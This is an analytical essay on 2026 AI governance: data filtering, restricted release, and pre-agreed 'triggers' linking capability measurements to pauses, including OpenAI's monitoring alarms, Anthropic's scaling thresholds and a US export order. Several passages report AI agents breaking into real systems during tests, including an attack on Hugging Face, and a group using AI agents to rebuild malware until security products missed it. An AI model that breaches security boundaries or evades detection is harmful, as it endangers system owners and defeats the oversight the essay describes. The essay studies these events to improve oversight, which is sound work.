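A developer can try to leave a dangerous skill out of a model before releasing it. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and released as an open-weight model in November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The filtering doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model.

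Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot would not want to remove. People who download the model can also train it on the missing material. Filtering may work better for knowledge that a model can't easily infer, such as unusual laboratory methods, and it has the great advantage of not reducing honest users' privacy.

Restricted release leaves a model's abilities intact but limits who can use them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, while its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.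 If other developers kept to the trend, the selected organisations had roughly seven months to prepare.

Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, after about two months, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The combination of restricted access and these safeguards seems to have worked fairly well so far. The only misuse of a model of this class in Anthropic's September report was one case of distillation. A criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. However, restricting access favours those the developer selects, who are unlikely to include small organisations that run vulnerable software. It also depends on the developer preventing theft of the model's weights.

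Stronger defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including one nobody can monitor. Anthropic found that none of the cyberattacks in its report depended on a completely new technique. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched software, exposed services and deceptive emails, and AI let them work faster and target more victims. Companies already know how to close most of these gaps. In biology, firms that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences, and governments can stock vaccines and treatments.

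One Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. Defences that look only for known malware will therefore fail more often. Fixing the underlying flaw is better, provided that people install the fix. Attackers can study a published fix to learn where the flaw was, and Anthropic describes criminals racing to exploit such flaws before everyone has updated.

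## Deciding in advance what a result will trigger

A trigger ties a particular result to a particular response in advance and names the people who must carry it out. A developer that catches a customer misusing its model can close the account the same day, but when a measurement shows that the developer itself has gone too far, it is often unclear who must act. An evaluator may want to stop a release but have no power to do so, and a government with that power may never have said when it would use it. If nobody decides beforehand, the people with the most to lose from stopping will decide once the result is in.

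### The parts of a trigger

OpenAI adopted a small but nearly complete trigger in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch the company's strongest models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page three teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

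Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is much looser:

| Part | OpenAI's rule for monitoring alarms | Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Likely breaches of a critical security boundary | The rate at which AI capabilities improve, if automated research is a plausible cause |
| Threshold | One top-priority alarm | Twice the rate without much help from AI |
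| Who decides | The safety, security and research teams | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes | No deadline for deciding |
| Response | Pause the activity | Security research, full logs of critical development work, alignment tests, risk reports with outside review |
| How to lift it | Show that the alarm was false | No procedure |

The two rules also differ in what happens when people are unsure. Under OpenAI's rule, an unresolved alarm leads to a pause, whereas under Anthropic's, development continues until the company decides it has crossed the threshold.

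Anthropic's policy carefully defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' progress in one. Its example is a year in which more compute and better methods together are worth a ninefold increase in training compute. At a doubled rate, that year's progress would be worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

Anthropic's original policy also included a sixfold buffer between current models and a danger level. With growth of ninefold a year, that buffer would give about ten months' warning, and at the doubled rate only five. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much further development would add to a model's abilities. These can be more accurate than a fixed number but are also easier to skew.

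Who decides matters because the evidence will rarely be clear. Brinsa identifies Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as Sam McCandlish, so he and another co-founder judge whether the company has crossed its own threshold. An agreement between rivals could give that job to an outside evaluator instead.

People will hesitate to trigger a pause that they cannot easily lift. One solution would be a pause that starts at once and lapses after 30 days unless a panel of evaluators confirms it. The developer could appeal in the meantime. A false alarm would then delay the developer by about a month. The 30-day length is only an example, and the panel would need enough access to reach a decision in that time.

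### Acting on an uncertain score

Suppose several developers agree to pause if AI progress at any of them reaches twice its old rate. METR's main estimate for Anthropic, based on scores on a capability index, was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would carry on if the rule used the main estimate, but pause if it used the upper bound.

If the errors roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Whether that justifies a pause depends on the costs. Call the cost of pausing C, and the harm that a pause would prevent if the developer really has crossed the threshold L. Pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a crossing is greater than C/L. Every rule for handling uncertainty therefore contains an assumption about costs, even if nobody has stated it:

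| The developer pauses when 2 is below | Central estimate at which this happens | Cost of pausing for which this is the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate | 2.0 | Half the harm prevented |
| The point that the true figure has a 20% chance of exceeding | 1.7 | One fifth of the harm prevented |
| The upper bound | 1.36 | One fortieth of the harm prevented |

A developer that pauses needlessly loses sales and part of its lead, and useful products are delayed. False alarms also make an agreement harder to sustain. Missing a real crossing of the threshold leaves less time to check stronger models. If the rate of progress has doubled, noticing three months late allows as much progress as six months did before.

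If the central estimate decided when to pause, a developer whose true figure was exactly 2 would escape a pause about half the time. If the upper bound decided, a developer whose true figure was only 1.5 would usually have to pause. The parties could avoid some of both errors by using two responses. A developer would have to run extra tests and tell the evaluators when the upper bound passed 2, which is a small burden, and would have to pause only when the central estimate passed 2. With a central estimate of 1.9, Anthropic would be running the extra tests but not pausing.

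This calculation covers only the noise in each model's score. METR got central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable methods, so the parties would also need to agree on a method before anyone saw the data. Otherwise each developer could choose the analysis that kept its result below the threshold.

### Anthropic declares its threshold met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares three versions of the same passage in Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might meet the threshold imminently. It based the 10 November declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current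 ones.

METR had said on 5 November that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. The next day, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's findings to argue that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. This criticism may have hastened the declaration, although Anthropic had already warned that it might be close to the threshold before METR published anything.

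The policy allows Anthropic to count expected progress as well as observed progress. This is sensible because benchmarks reflect faster research only after it has produced a model. But it also makes the decision very hard to check. METR could not publish the forecasts it saw, and according to Zinner the filing omits which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, and when. False statements in a prospectus can bring legal liability, which is some reason to believe the declaration. But the declaration alone doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down, because in the policy Anthropic promises a delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

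Very little had visibly changed by early December. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. On 2 December its policy page still listed the July version as current. Most of the responses in that version are things the company planned to do anyway.

It is unclear which duties the declaration triggered. The policy requires outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. A day before the declaration, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. If the declaration applies only to future models, the review may not be required yet.

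### Slower training after the summer's incidents

OpenAI's pause in August was a more substantial response to evidence. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

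OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until they could meet stricter security rules. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would take about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It accepted these delays and the extra computing under a rule it had written itself.

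Outsiders had to take nearly all of this on trust. OpenAI made the decision and described the result, but it did not publish how much compute it had taken out of use or what evidence would be enough to start the largest run. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the White House learned of the delay because OpenAI chose to tell it. A rival could not have distinguished this pause from OpenAI moving the same chips to other research. The compute accounts that Dean and Larsen propose would have helped rivals tell the difference.

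Anthropic had a similar problem. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during tests. Cotra writes that Anthropic also said it had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety. So two competitors slowed the same kind of training in the same summer without an agreement. That is mildly encouraging, but both had just had embarrassing incidents, and each had its own reasons to fix its systems before continuing.

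### The government forces two models offline

The US government restricted access to two Anthropic models without having published a threshold for doing so. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day.

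The government was concerned about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to infer the likely legal basis from press reports. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

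It was just as unclear what would get the controls lifted. In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models for testing, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

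Such a scale would give the government a quantity on which to set a threshold, which was part of what was missing in June. Without a threshold, other developers could not learn from the case how weak a safeguard had to be before officials would act. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so the uncertainty affected more than one company.

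The order showed that someone outside a developer could stop a model quickly. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic obeyed the legal order within hours. However, the order restricted access to two finished models and did not prevent Anthropic from training their successors.

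### Can a voluntary scheme be enough?

People who favour starting with voluntary commitments think that companies can adopt them soon, learn what works and build support for laws. They don't usually think the commitments are sufficient on their own. Anthropic has said that it originally saw its capability thresholds this way. When it reached one, it would introduce its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Concern for their reputation can lead companies to keep such commitments for a while, because publicly breaking a specific promise gives customers, staff and legislators a reason to distrust them.

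Cotra agrees that companies should keep slowing down on their own when they need to, but expects that a lasting reduction in risk will require common standards, enforced uniformly and internationally. She thinks nobody yet knows enough to write them. On this view, gathering evidence has to come before enforcing standards, because a law passed too early might require the wrong thing.

Critics answer that measurement without legal force can make a company look responsible without changing how it behaves. If a visit from evaluators reassures legislators enough to delay a law, the measurement has done harm. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading developers. It would test models that companies volunteered, up to 30 days before release. Taylor (2026), who set up the US government's AI testing centre, objects in *AI Systems Are Getting More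 Powerful* that this puts the measurement inside the institutions it is meant to measure.

Suppose an evaluator concludes a week before launch that a new model from a signatory to the voluntary White House accord is too dangerous to release, and the company's chief executive disagrees. The evaluator can warn the board, and can tell the public if its contract permits. The board can stop the launch, but the other signatories can't, and the accord gives the government no power to do so.

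At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, only when their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models add the same risk anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so people who work at the company keep the final say.

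The critics are right about this gap, and reputation doesn't close it. But the June order shows that legal force alone is a poor substitute for a well-designed trigger. An official with wide powers and no published standard can stop a safe model, ignore a dangerous one or favour one company over another, and outsiders will struggle to tell which has happened. OpenAI's pause is the best evidence for the voluntary approach, but it delayed the company by weeks, and no voluntary rule was tested in 2026 in a case where following it would have meant a permanent loss of position.

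Governments can also apply pressure without a ban. Taylor suggests that federal agencies buy only AI systems that come with evidence from public, standardised tests. The government has used its purchasing this way since 1995 to create a market for properly tested encryption products. This would make federal spending on AI depend on the measurements even before Congress agreed on a policy. It would have less effect on models that developers use only internally, because those aren't sold.

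### How a trigger can fail after it has worked

When a measurement shows a problem, the people who have to respond may dispute it. Anthropic's doubling rule is quite precise, yet informed people disagreed about whether the company had crossed its threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had done so by 15 July, while most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The evidence can be weakest where a decision is needed. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite took people 16 hours or more. The parties could agree to use the middle of three estimates if evaluators disagree. This would prevent a dispute from postponing the response indefinitely, although the chosen estimate could still be wrong.

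Delay can also come from the reporting schedule. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report may describe the company as it was 30 days earlier. A model that crossed a threshold just after one report's cut-off date could go unreported for about seven months, which at the doubled rate would bring as much progress as 14 months at the old rate. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared 113 days later. A separate rule requires Anthropic to complete an analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic decides that it does. Faster rules can also start late. OpenAI's 30 minutes begin when a monitor raises an alarm, and according to Taylor, Hugging Face had detected and contained the July intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

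Better procedures do less to fix the fear of losing ground. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a model beyond the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if all of them can make a strong case that their models are safe. Neither promise applies when close rivals have weak safeguards, which is the most dangerous case. If two equally advanced developers both adopted this policy, neither would have to wait. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will pace its work only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to automate AI research. A trigger that applied to every leading developer would remove much of this pressure if they could verify each other's response.

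Developers can also rewrite a threshold as they approach it. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since April 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that simpler statements gave way to more detailed ones. The July revision made clear that the threshold is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown. If progress would otherwise have fallen to half its old rate and AI restored it, AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count this as a crossing. Anthropic reasons, fairly, that such a trend may continue steadily instead of accelerating. But the revision took effect on 8 July, one week before the date by which METR thought a crossing was plausible.

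Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after the change, so the change was probably not an attempt to avoid ever doing so. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies of its revisions, so outsiders can see what changed. GovAI defends an earlier and larger retreat, the removal of the pledge to pause, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. But it also worries that other companies will use that removal as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

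Rules need to change because the tests go out of date quickly. After each revision, developers could report their results under both the old and the new wording for at least one reporting period. If the two results differed, an outside evaluator should decide which one counted, because at Anthropic the two officials who judge the company's risks also propose changes to the policy.
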